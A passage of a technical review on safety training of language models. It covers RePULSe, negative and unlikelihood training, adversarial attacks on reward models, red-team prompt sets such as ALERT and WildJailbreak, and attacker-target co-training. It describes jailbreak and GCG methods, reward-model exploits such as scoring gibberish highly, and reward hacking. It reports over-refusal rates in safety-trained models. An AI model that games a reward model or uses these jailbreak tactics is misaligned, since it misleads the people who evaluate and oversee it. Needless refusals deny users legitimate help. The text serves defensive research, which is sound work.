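Another of their results lets us calculate how small that loss of reward can be. A model's return falls short of the optimum by the KL weight times the model's divergence from the optimal model. If the optimal model's failure rate is ε, removing all its bad outputs and rescaling the rest creates a divergence of −log(1 − ε), or about ε when failures are rare. With a KL weight of 2 and a failure rate of one in a thousand, the loss is only about 0.002 reward points, so in principle removing rare failures barely lowers the return. If a nearly converged model loses much more than that, training has changed outputs it should have left alone.

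### Earlier training on unwanted text

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, applied the same log-probability penalty to small dialogue models. They wrote a list of 500 malicious replies, searched for inputs that made the model likely to give them, and lowered the log-probability of each reply to the input they found. They also kept training on normal dialogue to preserve the model's abilities. On a dataset of technical support chats, the search succeeded for 16.4% of the listed replies before this training and 0% after it. The penalty also carried over to similar replies that they had not trained against, for which the search's success rate fell from 12.6% to 2%.

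The penalty also sometimes made words that were common in the malicious replies, such as "you" and "are", unlikely in ordinary text. To address this, He and Glass exempted the most frequent words from the penalty.

Unlikelihood training, a later method with a gentler penalty, minimises −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. Its gradient is the RePULSe gradient multiplied by p/(1 − p), so a token with probability 0.001 is pushed down about a thousandth as strongly. Zhao and colleagues considered this method for RePULSe and thought it might work well early in training but poorly against rare outputs.

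Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, pair each unwanted token with an alternative, which they sample from the model's own top predictions. If s⁻ and s⁺ are the model's internal scores for the unwanted token and the alternative, the loss is

log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

Each CRINGE update lowers s⁻ and raises s⁺ by the same amount, so the method determines where the removed probability goes. In a test with toxic prompts, a classifier rated 94.5% of the trained model's replies safe, compared with 86.7% for unlikelihood training and 59.4% for the original model. A further round of training on the model's own outputs raised this to 99.9%, although the same classifier had also labelled the training data for that round. CRINGE's updates also shrink as the unwanted token becomes less likely, falling to about a thousandth of full strength once the token is a thousand times less likely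 than its alternative. RePULSe continues to train against outputs that are already rare, which is the reason to use it, but this also gives it more opportunity to do damage.

Training against a text also exposes the model to it. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model can learn from text that it was only ever penalised for. Roger trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, to give 2,560 random passwords a very low probability after the word "regular", then to produce 95% of them after "reverse". The model had only ever been penalised for the remaining 5%, yet after "reverse", at the best point in training, it gave their tokens an average probability of about 4.3%, 13% above the 3.8% expected by chance.

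The effect was small and needed special conditions, including the two prefixes and freezing half the network while training the model to avoid the passwords. RePULSe's generator can start as a copy of the target model, in which case it has little new information to transfer. The risk would be greater if a developer used a generator containing information that the target model lacked, such as how to make weapons.

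### Where the removed probability goes

When training lowers the probability of one output, the probabilities of others have to rise. In the simplest model, each output has its own independent score, and lowering the log-probability of one output raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive this rule for individual tokens in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. In the four-output example, the suppression term's pushes add up to −0.1, and 0.09 of that returns to A as an upward push. This outweighs the direct push of −0.012, so the suppression term raises A's score overall.

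Zhu and colleagues found that this redistribution can work well. They trained two models on mathematics problems using only penalties for wrong answers. The models improved and often matched models trained with full reinforcement learning, and their answers stayed about as varied as before.

But Zhu and colleagues penalised the model's own answers, many of which were fairly likely. Penalising rare outputs has a different effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which most of the removed probability goes to the output that was already most likely. The effect is stronger when the penalised output is rarer, and if the model is confident, every other output can become less likely. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that the most likely alternative receives the largest increase in score, and *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves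 that a stronger penalty never makes the remaining alternatives more varied and usually makes them less so.

RePULSe penalises rare outputs by design, so some squeezing is likely. In the four-output example, a small step that penalises only C makes A more likely and B, C and D less likely. The drop in D is useful because it suppresses a failure the generator may have missed, but the drop in B reduces variety.

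Squeezing is more dangerous when the most likely output is itself harmful, as it sometimes is for Llama-3.2-1B. The reward term should correct such cases, because the target model often generates its most likely output, which the reward model can then penalise.

### When wanted outputs become less likely

In a real network, the scores of different outputs depend on shared weights, so lowering one output's score can also lower the scores of similar outputs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied this in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs and widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred output and the rejected one. The gap can widen while both probabilities fall, which they call likelihood displacement. When they trained the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85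 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

They found the same problem in safety training. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the training pairs both outputs were refusals, so training often penalised one refusal in favour of another. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose outputs had the least similar internal representations prevented the drop. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on good outputs also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering the pairs did.

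RePULSe should avoid the worst of this as long as the generator complies with harmful requests, because compliance is very different from refusal. The danger would be greater with a target model that is already safe, because if the generator cannot find a harmful answer, its lowest-scoring outputs may be clumsy refusals. The suppression term would then penalise refusals, much as in the Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiment.

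RePULSe raises the probability of good outputs at every step, using the target model's own samples, but that may not be enough to prevent displacement. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found displacement in GRPO, which also trains on the model's own samples. After a single update, some correct answers had barely gained probability or had lost it. This happened most when the wrong answers in the same group were nearly right. Removing the penalties altogether lowered one model's average score on mathematics benchmarks by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues instead weakened the penalty on the tokens that did the most damage to correct answers.

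Displacement can also build up until training collapses. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. In one run, the probability of correct responses declined slowly from about step 60, while rewards were still rising, then dropped sharply after step 120. According to their analysis, penalties lower the probability of correct responses when the penalised responses are unlikely and have internal representations similar to those of correct ones. RePULSe meets the first condition because it is designed to penalise unlikely responses. But search results, which the model did not write, made the problem worse in the search experiments, whereas RePULSe's experiments used short answers without tools.

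How far RePULSe meets the second condition depends on what the generator writes. In Zhao and colleagues' SmolLM examples, harmful answers and refusals often began with the same kind of compliment, such as "What a great question!" The suppression term penalises the whole output, including words that also appear in refusals. This does little harm where the target model gives a word a probability close to one, because the gradient there is close to zero, but it could matter where the probability is lower.

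Several parts of RePULSe could limit the damage. The KL penalty discourages large changes from the original model, and a small α keeps the suppression term from overwhelming the reward term. If the removed probability goes to another bad output that is still rare, that output's share of σ grows, and the generator should start to produce it. But RePULSe does not distinguish harmful words from harmless ones within an output.

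*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a model away from a copy of itself that has been instructed to reason badly, for example by being careless. It penalises a token only if those instructions make the token more likely, and it limits the size of the penalty. The method raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.3 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on model size. RePULSe already compares the generator with the target model at every token, through the twists that train the generator. It could use the same comparison to choose which tokens the suppression term should leave alone.

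## RePULSe: what the experiments show

Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of a bad output exactly. They then tested it on two chat models, where they had to estimate this probability by sampling.

### The toy test

The target model was DistilGPT2, a small older language model. It had one prompt, "This man is a", and could write at most two tokens. The reward was a toxicity classifier's score for non-toxic text. An output counted as bad if it contained any token from a short, hand-picked list of mostly swear words. One pass of the model gives the probability of a listed first token, and about 50,000 more passes, one for each remaining first token, give the probability of a listed second token.

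Zhao and colleagues plot their results as curves and do not state the final values. PPO and REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, reduced the probability of a bad output quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it throughout training and finished much lower, with nearly the same average reward. The flattening of the PPO and REINFORCE curves fits the slow 1/t decline calculated earlier for ordinary training.

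Those runs had no KL penalty, so nothing forced a trade-off between reward and safety. The researchers also compared RePULSe with REINFORCE on the simplified transformed reward, using a KL penalty of weight 10 and three random seeds. At similar average return, RePULSe again had the lower probability of bad outputs.

This is the only RePULSe experiment that defines bad outputs independently of the reward model. It is also the easiest for the generator, which saw 500 outputs to the same prompt at every step, compared with four or five in the larger experiments.

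### Two larger models

Both larger experiments trained on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary, and tested on held-out prompts from the same sources.

| | SmolLM experiment | Llama experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
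| Usual range of scores | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Bad output | score below −5 | score below −7 |
| KL weight | 0.2 | 2 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |
| Test outputs per seed | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE, REINFORCE with the transformed reward, and a version of RePULSe without a learned generator. They ran each method with various settings and plotted average return against the share of bad outputs. For each group of methods, they then drew a frontier through the settings that no other setting in the group beat on both measures.

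On Llama, RePULSe had a better frontier than the other methods. On SmolLM, its frontier was better only at low rates of bad outputs, so a developer willing to accept a higher rate would gain nothing from the learned generator. In this comparison, RePULSe made half as many updates to the target model as the other methods. When the researchers gave every method the same number of updates, RePULSe's advantage grew in both experiments.

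The frontiers probably make methods with more settings look better than they are, because each extra combination is another chance to produce a point on the frontier. RePULSe has α, β and a learning rate for the generator, none of which plain REINFORCE needs. Averaging over seeds limits this effect.

The failures in these experiments were much more common than the one-in-a-million failures that motivated the method. In the appendix, Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores of the worst outputs instead of counting bad ones. They chose what fraction to include so that the scores would resemble those below the thresholds for a bad output. They used the worst 0.01% for SmolLM and the worst 0.3% for Llama, which suggests failure rates of roughly one in 10,000 and three in 1,000.

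At those rates, about one SmolLM batch in 40 and one Llama batch in five would still contain a bad output, so ordinary training would still get some signal, though a weaker one. A one-in-a-million failure would have only a 5% chance of appearing at all among the 50,000 test outputs from a SmolLM run, so the test could not show whether RePULSe had reduced such failures.

RePULSe again had the better frontier on the worst-output measure, although on SmolLM only for the larger values of β. The SmolLM result is based on little data, since 0.01% of 50,000 outputs is five per trained model.

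### Removing the learned generator

The version without a learned generator is the most important comparison for judging what the generator adds. It keeps the suppression term but applies it to the target model's own samples. In the importance weight p · exp(−βr) / q, the generator q is then the target model p, so the two cancel and each output's weight depends only on its score. Training therefore lowers the probability of whichever of the five samples scored worst, even if all five are acceptable.

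In the four-output example, such a batch almost never contains the bad outputs, C and D. If it contains four As and one B, then at β = 5 nearly all the suppression falls on B, which is only mediocre.

Zhao and colleagues found that RePULSe had a better frontier at low failure rates with the learned generator than without it, even though the version without it made twice as many updates to the target model. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for the generator, because it rules out the explanation that any extra penalty on low scores would have done as well, and it accounts for the compute used to sample from the generator.

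The experiments do not show how complex the generator has to be. In the larger experiments, training it with distributional policy gradient gave a worse trade-off than contrastive twist learning, though the two did about equally well in the toy test. But the paper reports no run with a source of bad outputs that needs less compute, such as a fixed model without safety training, or with a generator trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the negated reward. Either might provide much of the benefit.

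### The attack test

Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the target model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a harmful request. They picked ten held-out prompts by hand and ran 250 search steps on each to produce a ten-token string to add to the prompt. They then drew 1,000 outputs per attacked prompt and counted the attack as a success if any output scored below the threshold.

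RePULSe had the better tradeoff between return and attack success on SmolLM. On Llama, it improved robustness when α was high. Zhao and colleagues call RePULSe "more adversarially robust" in the abstract, but the data better support their weaker claim in the results that it "appears to reduce" attack success.

Ten prompts are too few to estimate the attack success rate precisely. If attacks succeed on three of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on similar prompts runs from 7% to 65%. Repeating the test with five or ten seeds does not fix this, because every run uses the same ten prompts. The error bars show only how much the result varies between training runs, so they don't indicate how much it would vary with other prompts.

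The success rule is also very sensitive. A model that writes a bad output once in 1,400 tries on an attacked prompt fails the test about half the time. So part of the improvement may come from the lower rate of rare bad outputs that the main experiments already measured, rather than from resistance to the attack. Some of the successful attacks were also weak. One prompt asked which vaccines permanently change a person's DNA, and the SmolLM answer that counted as a successful attack began its list with tetracycline, an antibiotic.

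GCG was the only attack in the test. A model can resist the strange-looking strings GCG produces and still comply when a harmful request is reworded in ordinary language, as Hu and colleagues found with requests put in the past tense.

### What the models wrote

The appendix shows outputs from late in training for six prompts, four harmful and two ordinary. The SmolLM target model did not clearly refuse any of the four harmful requests. It praised the question and then began a disclaimer that it had no personal experiences or opinions. The 20-token limit cut off two of the four outputs at the word "but". The reward model scored only the text within that limit, so a low rate of bad outputs in this experiment means only that the model's openings were acceptable. The Llama target model, which had 100 tokens available, refused all four requests outright.

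The Llama generator's answers to the harmful requests were often poor. When asked for insults, it mostly named categories of prejudice. When asked an ordinary question about unblocking a drain, it gave nearly sensible instructions that listed a caulk gun among the materials. Zhao and colleagues set their thresholds low enough that most nonsense scored above them. The generator's output on ordinary prompts therefore probably contributed little to the measured drop in bad outputs, except through generalisation.

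All of these examples come from very weak models. A more capable generator would write more competent harmful answers, which are closer to what a developer wants to suppress.

### Training time and scale

RePULSe's advantage depends on the target model being close to convergence. Zhao and colleagues chose fairly strong KL penalties so that training would nearly converge with the compute they had. Under those conditions, increasing the passes over the prompts from two to four improved the ordinary methods only modestly, so RePULSe lost little by using half its samples for the generator.

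With weaker penalties, the models were still improving after two passes. RePULSe could beat the other methods when they also had two passes, but it fell far short of them when they had four. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore have done better to spend it on more ordinary training. The researchers expect RePULSe to eventually outperform the other methods in this case too, as it did in the toy test without a penalty, but they could not train long enough to check.

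One SmolLM run took about two hours on a single GPU, and one Llama run took a little over four hours on four GPUs. The paper by Zhao and colleagues appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. A brief search in late 2026 found no replications, tests on larger models or successors to the method.

### One reward model in every role

Each of the two larger experiments uses one reward model to shape σ, reward the target model, classify test outputs as bad and determine whether an attack worked. If that reward model scores a harmful answer too highly, neither training nor testing will identify the answer as bad.

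Zhao and colleagues chose the thresholds by reading outputs, and found that most outputs below the thresholds were egregiously bad. This check guards against counting acceptable outputs as bad. They acknowledge that such strict thresholds miss some bad outputs but do not estimate how many.

The competing methods train on the same reward model, so they share this weakness. But the weakness may favour RePULSe in the comparison, because RePULSe pushes hardest on the lowest scores, which are the only ones the test counts. If training replaced Llama answers scoring −8 with equally harmful ones scoring −6, the measured failure rate would fall to zero with no gain in safety. Human readers or a different reward model could check for this by judging the same test outputs, but the paper reports no such check.

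### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

RePULSe steers its generator away from bad outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, but a developer can train a different generator to produce them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) built such a generator in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. Their method, Adv-RM, aims to make the reward model itself more reliable.

Their generator starts as an ordinary chat model and trains by reinforcement learning against two reward models, R₁, which it attacks, and R₂, which acts as a second opinion. For an output y to prompt x, it earns

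R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x)

where T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives the original chat model's outputs to that prompt. An output below T(x) always earns less than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12, so the generator looks mainly for outputs that R₂ rates very badly, as long as R₁ still rates them above average.

The researchers tested Adv-RM on three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the generator's output higher than an ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one. The judges compared 50 pairs per method. The table compares Adv-RM with an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, and with a chat model trained on the reward model for three times as long as was useful.

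| Reward model under attack | Adv-RM | Synonym swaps | Overtrained chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The last column resembles ordinary training in RePULSe's experiments. A model trained only to get high scores finds some of the reward model's mistakes by chance, but a model trained to look for mistakes finds many more. The mistakes differed by reward model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340B one gave high scores to text without punctuation.

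Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these outputs to the reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary output as the preferred choice, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Chat models trained with the new reward model improved for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, with the score rising while quality fell. The process used about three times as much computation as standard training.

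Using more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting chat models worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the generator's outputs. The method also misses any bad output that both reward models score highly.

A further difficulty for RePULSe is that the reward-model mistakes Adv-RM found mostly involved garbled text, not well-written harmful advice. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, retraining raised the overall score from 83.3% to 84.0%, but the safety score fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. So there is no sign yet that this kind of training helps a reward model recognise the harmful answers that RePULSe would otherwise not train against.

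### Later attacks and defences

Later work suggests that two rounds of training against one generator are unlikely to be enough. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) let the generator search beyond readable language. The generator writes normal text, a fixed rule replaces each token with another, and the reward model scores the resulting gibberish. The generator trains only on that score.

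One version of the attack received an average score of 43.8 from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a larger relative of the reward model in RePULSe's Llama experiment. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5, and all 800 of the attack's gibberish outputs outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the reward model does not give high scores to all nonsense, and the generator had to learn which nonsense would score well.

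Zhang and colleagues did not test the 1B version that RePULSe used, and their attack had two advantages that RePULSe's target model lacks. It had no KL penalty to keep it close to ordinary text, and it could write up to 2,048 tokens. In another version of the attack, used to test the effect of length, the first 256 tokens earned a negative score on average, and the score passed GPT-5's average only near the full length. RePULSe's 100-token outputs are probably too short to raise the score much in this way. The result still shows that a reward model with excellent benchmark scores can be far from human judgement once an attack optimises against it.

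*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests whether training a reward model against one kind of attack protects it against others. The researchers note that Adv-RM's evaluation left this question open. They used fixed attack procedures instead of a learned generator. Three of the four attacks edit a rejected response for up to 512 steps, until it outscores the preferred one. The fourth inserts an irrelevant sentence into a good response and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded after each kind of training.

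| Reward model trained against | Typos and word shuffles | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typos and word shuffles | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

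Training against one kind of attack only partly protected the model against others. Training against inserted sentences nearly eliminated the model's vulnerability to them, while training against the edits barely changed it. Swaps proposed by a language model, which none of the training included, still succeeded almost every time, though the combined training raised the average number of edits from 49 to 83. The success rates are high partly because the attacks were allowed up to 512 steps.

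The combined training improved the chat models later trained with the reward model. With the stronger of two KL penalties, an AI judge preferred their answers in 46.1% of comparisons with models trained on the ordinary reward model, preferred the other models' answers in 39.9%, and rated the rest as ties. Tamber and colleagues also found that the chat models drifted less from their starting point, which is consistent with less reward hacking. This kind of reward model could replace the one in RePULSe without changing the method, but the developer would still need a separate judge to tell whether the remaining failures had become rarer or only harder for the reward model to detect.

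## Fixed red-team prompt sets: what they contain and leave out

RePULSe's generator doesn't write prompts, so the failures it can find depend on the stored prompts it is given. Zhao and colleagues took the adversarial prompts from the public collection introduced in *ALERT* (Tedeschi, Friedrich et al., 2024).

### From crowdworkers to ALERT

ALERT began with attacks that people wrote for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The AI company Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the US to talk to its models and try to make them say harmful things. The workers chose their own topics and produced 38,961 attacks, most of them one to four turns long. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one.

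The contents of the set released by Ganguli and colleagues depend heavily on who took part. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers, who were paid per batch of conversations, filled in the same template repeatedly. Ganguli and colleagues also report that they saw no requests for harmful code, although their models had learned some Python. They note that the set lacks role-play attacks too, even though the company's own staff could make a model misbehave by asking it to play a malevolent character.

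Tedeschi and colleagues turned this material into ALERT in four steps:

1. They kept only the first message of each conversation.
2. They used keywords and classifiers to discard harmless messages and sort the rest into 32 categories of harm, under six headings such as hate speech, criminal planning and weapons. This left about 10,000 prompts.
3. They filled the thin categories from templates, which a language model then rephrased, so that every category had at least 100 prompts. This brought the total to about 15,000.
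4. They made about 30,000 adversarial versions in four styles: adding text before the request, adding text after it, altering a few words, and jailbreaks that use role-play.

The first step removes any attack that builds up over several turns. The fourth step disguises existing requests but adds no new kinds of harm. ALERT is also only in English.

When Tedeschi and colleagues tested ten models, the role-play jailbreaks were the most successful of the four prompt styles against eight of them. These jailbreaks drew unsafe answers from GPT-4 on 7.6% of prompts, while no other style exceeded 1.7%. A developer who tested GPT-4 on only the other three styles would have missed the style that worked best against it.

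### WildJailbreak and current practice

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced a larger set, WildJailbreak, which draws on jailbreak attempts that people made on their own initiative. Researchers from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities used GPT-4 to find about 105,000 examples of jailbreak tactics in public chat logs, then grouped them into about 5,700 distinct tactics. Language models combined two to seven tactics at a time to disguise harmful requests that GPT-4 had written. WildJailbreak has 262,000 prompts, each paired with a response. About half of the prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

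These sets date from 2022 to 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones their builders tested, but researchers still use the sets. Zhao and colleagues used ALERT in 2025. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained on WildJailbreak's plain harmless prompts and tested on its adversarial ones and on several other sets from 2023 and 2024.

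### Training on stored prompts

A developer can run reinforcement learning on the target model's own answers, but can also store answers with the prompts for use in training. Tedeschi and colleagues paired safe and unsafe answers that different models gave to the same prompt, for use in direct preference optimisation. Anthropic trained a reward model on its workers' choices between replies.

WildJailbreak can be used for the simplest approach, which is to fine-tune the target model to imitate written responses: refusals for harmful prompts and helpful answers for harmless ones. The researchers tested this by training Llama 2 7B on general instructions, with the refusals taken out, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The first three columns below give the share of harmful prompts that still worked. The last gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

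| Safety data added | Plain requests from HarmBench | Human-written jailbreak templates | WildJailbreak's held-out attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial prompts only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

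Training on undisguised harmful prompts nearly eliminated compliance with such prompts but did little against disguised ones. When the red-team set contained only harmful prompts, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like attacks, even though it was also trained on a large set of ordinary instructions. A set therefore needs harmless prompts that resemble attacks, since ordinary prompts are evidently not enough to prevent over-refusal.

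Tedeschi and colleagues warn that ALERT cannot detect needless refusals and recommend testing helpfulness separately. RePULSe's mixture of ALERT and ordinary prompts may have the same limitation, although a reward model that gives needless refusals a low score would reduce the risk.

### Testing on stored prompts

To test a model on ALERT, a developer sends it every prompt and has a classifier label each answer safe or unsafe. The safety score is the share labeled safe. Every model gets the same prompts, so a developer can compare models, or versions of one model, without differences in the prompts affecting the scores.

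The categories help locate a problem. GPT-4 answered 99.2% of ALERT's plain prompts safely, but only 82.1% of those about cannabis. A developer in a country where cannabis is legal might leave that category out. Anyone can also read the prompts and find out where they came from, which is harder when a generator produces new attacks for each model.

Stored prompts also take little compute to use, because the target model only has to answer them. By contrast, GCG, the attack that Zhao and colleagues used to test RePULSe, takes about 20 minutes on a high-end GPU to produce one prompt for a model with seven billion parameters, according to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024).

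People can also recognise harms that a reward model misses. Among the five most common kinds of attack in Anthropic's set, the workers had relatively more success with non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating, than with hate speech or incitement to violence. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that harms like lying and cheating are subtler. A generator would miss any of these harms to which its reward model gives a good score. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, because reviewers agreed only moderately on which attacks had succeeded.

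Identical prompts do not guarantee comparable scores. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the answers could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30% under the keyword-matching measures that earlier papers used. Tedeschi and colleagues' ALERT scores come from the original Llama Guard, while those in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024) come from Llama Guard 3, so the different classifiers might explain a gap between the two papers' scores. The original Llama Guard differed from human judgement on three of 100 examples, which is too much error to confidently rank GPT-4 (99.2%) against Llama 2 (99.98%).

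HarmBench fixes the answer length, the classifiers and a list of 510 harmful behaviours, but testers can use any attack method to write the prompts meant to produce those behaviours. A developer can therefore vary the attacks while keeping the goals of the test fixed. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and found none that worked on every model, though every model was vulnerable to at least one.

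### The coverage assumption

Training on a fixed set makes a model safer in use only if the prompts that cause later failures are similar enough to the stored ones for the training to carry over. The set also has to remain useful after the model has learned it.

The WildJailbreak experiment suggests that training carries over only partly to attacks from other sources. Training on the full data cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's own held-out attacks by a factor of about 40, but that of jailbreak templates from another source by a factor of only about five. Training may well help even less against new attacks, because the chat logs behind WildJailbreak probably contain many tactics that also appear in those templates.

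Earlier tests by Ganguli and colleagues on stored prompts had suggested that showing a model examples of good behaviour made it less toxic. But when crowdworkers attacked the models in live conversations, the model with those examples was no harder to attack than one without them. The researchers suggest that the stored prompts were less adversarial than the workers' attacks.

A fixed set also becomes less useful once models answer nearly all of its prompts safely. Llama 2's score on ALERT in 2024 corresponds to about three unsafe answers to some 15,000 plain prompts. Reinforcement learning on Llama 2's own answers would have had almost nothing to penalise, and a later model would have had almost no room to improve the score. A model with such a score may still give harmful answers. Tedeschi and colleagues scored one answer per prompt, whereas Angell and colleagues found harmful answers from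 every model they tested once they drew 10,000. Bullwinkel and colleagues, citing Nasr and colleagues (2025), note that models trained to resist stored attacks remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

RePULSe can keep the same prompts useful for longer, because its generator searches for the bad answers that remain, but it cannot make up for missing prompts. Suppose that 90% of a model's failures in use come from prompts similar to the stored ones, and that training carries over only to those prompts. Even a generator that found every bad answer could then reduce failures at most tenfold.

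Zhao and colleagues' main results cannot show how large that remainder is, because their test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. This is like testing only on WildJailbreak's held-out attacks, which succeeded 1.7% of the time, and leaving out the templates, which succeeded 14% of the time. Only their small GCG test used a different kind of prompt. They therefore present RePULSe as a complement to methods that search for prompts.

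### Refreshing stored attacks

Mazeika and colleagues also built a training method that updates its stored attacks without training a generator. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), keeps a pool of 180 attack strings, each with a target string t, the harmful text that the attack tries to make the model write. Running GCG from scratch at every training step would be far too slow, so R2D2 continues from the strings it already has:

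1. Pick eight attacks from the pool at random.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, to make t more likely under the current target model.
3. Update the target model to make t less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training it on ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

For an attack x, the two safety losses are

−log(1 − p(t | x)) and −log p(refusal | x)

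The first is the unlikelihood penalty applied to a whole string, so its effect weakens as the harmful text becomes less likely. R2D2 partly offsets this because GCG first changes the prompt to make the harmful text more likely again.

Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with R2D2 for 500 updates, which took 16 hours on eight GPUs. R2D2 updated each slot in its pool of attack prompts about 22 times on average. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against the trained model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version, the next most robust models against GCG. Jain and colleagues had earlier trained on a static set of harmful prompts, with negative results. The two experiments differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of refreshing the attacks.

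The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request. Refreshing the pool kept the attacks difficult for the current model, but they were all still GCG attacks. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that broad protection may require training against several kinds of attack. R2D2 was also somewhat less capable in general, scoring 6.0 on a conversation benchmark where Mistral's own chat model scored 6.5.

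### A learned attacker compared with human-written prompts

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares a prompt generator with prompts from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set (BAD). BAD contains about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to make three small chatbots say offensive things.

The generator is a copy of Llama-3.1 8B. It is rewarded when its text makes the target model produce unsafe text, and also when the target model assigns the attack a high probability. The second reward favours attacks that could come up in normal use over strange strings like those GCG produces. During training, the generator writes pairs of attacks on a frozen target model, and preference learning makes it more likely to write the higher-reward attack in each pair.

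The learned attacker drew unsafe replies 39.0% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the BAD prompts. When Hardy and colleagues used an untrained copy of Llama as the attacker, it drew unsafe replies 2.6% of the time, so the BAD prompts did barely better than ordinary text.

This is weaker evidence against human-written prompts than it seems. The BAD workers were attacking much smaller chatbots, while the target here was a version of Llama-3.1 8B without chat or safety training, which simply continues a text. The generator had trained against this same model, and the classifier that scored the replies had also provided the generator's training reward. The results also come from a single run. They show that an attacker can gain a lot by adapting to its target, but not how BAD would compare with a generator trained against a different model.

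A learned attacker's prompts can also be less varied than those in a stored set. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers with GRPO and found that the attacks tended to become more alike during training. They think this may limit how well the target model resists unfamiliar attacks. An attacker can reach a high success rate by repeatedly exploiting one weakness, while a stored set with a lower success rate may cover many.

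A higher attack success rate also does not establish that the attacks make better training data. In a small follow-up, Hardy and colleagues trained GPT-2, an older model without safety training, to prefer ordinary text to text from an attacker. This roughly halved the average unsafety score of its replies to attacks, but they report no matching run that trained on BAD. To settle the question, researchers need to compare target models trained on each kind of attack, as both Self-RedTeam and CHASE do.

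## Self-RedTeam: training attacker and target model together

Early methods trained a prompt generator against a fixed target model. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this with reinforcement learning in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Later methods also update the target model. The first of these trained the generator and target in alternating rounds, while Self-RedTeam updates both at every step.

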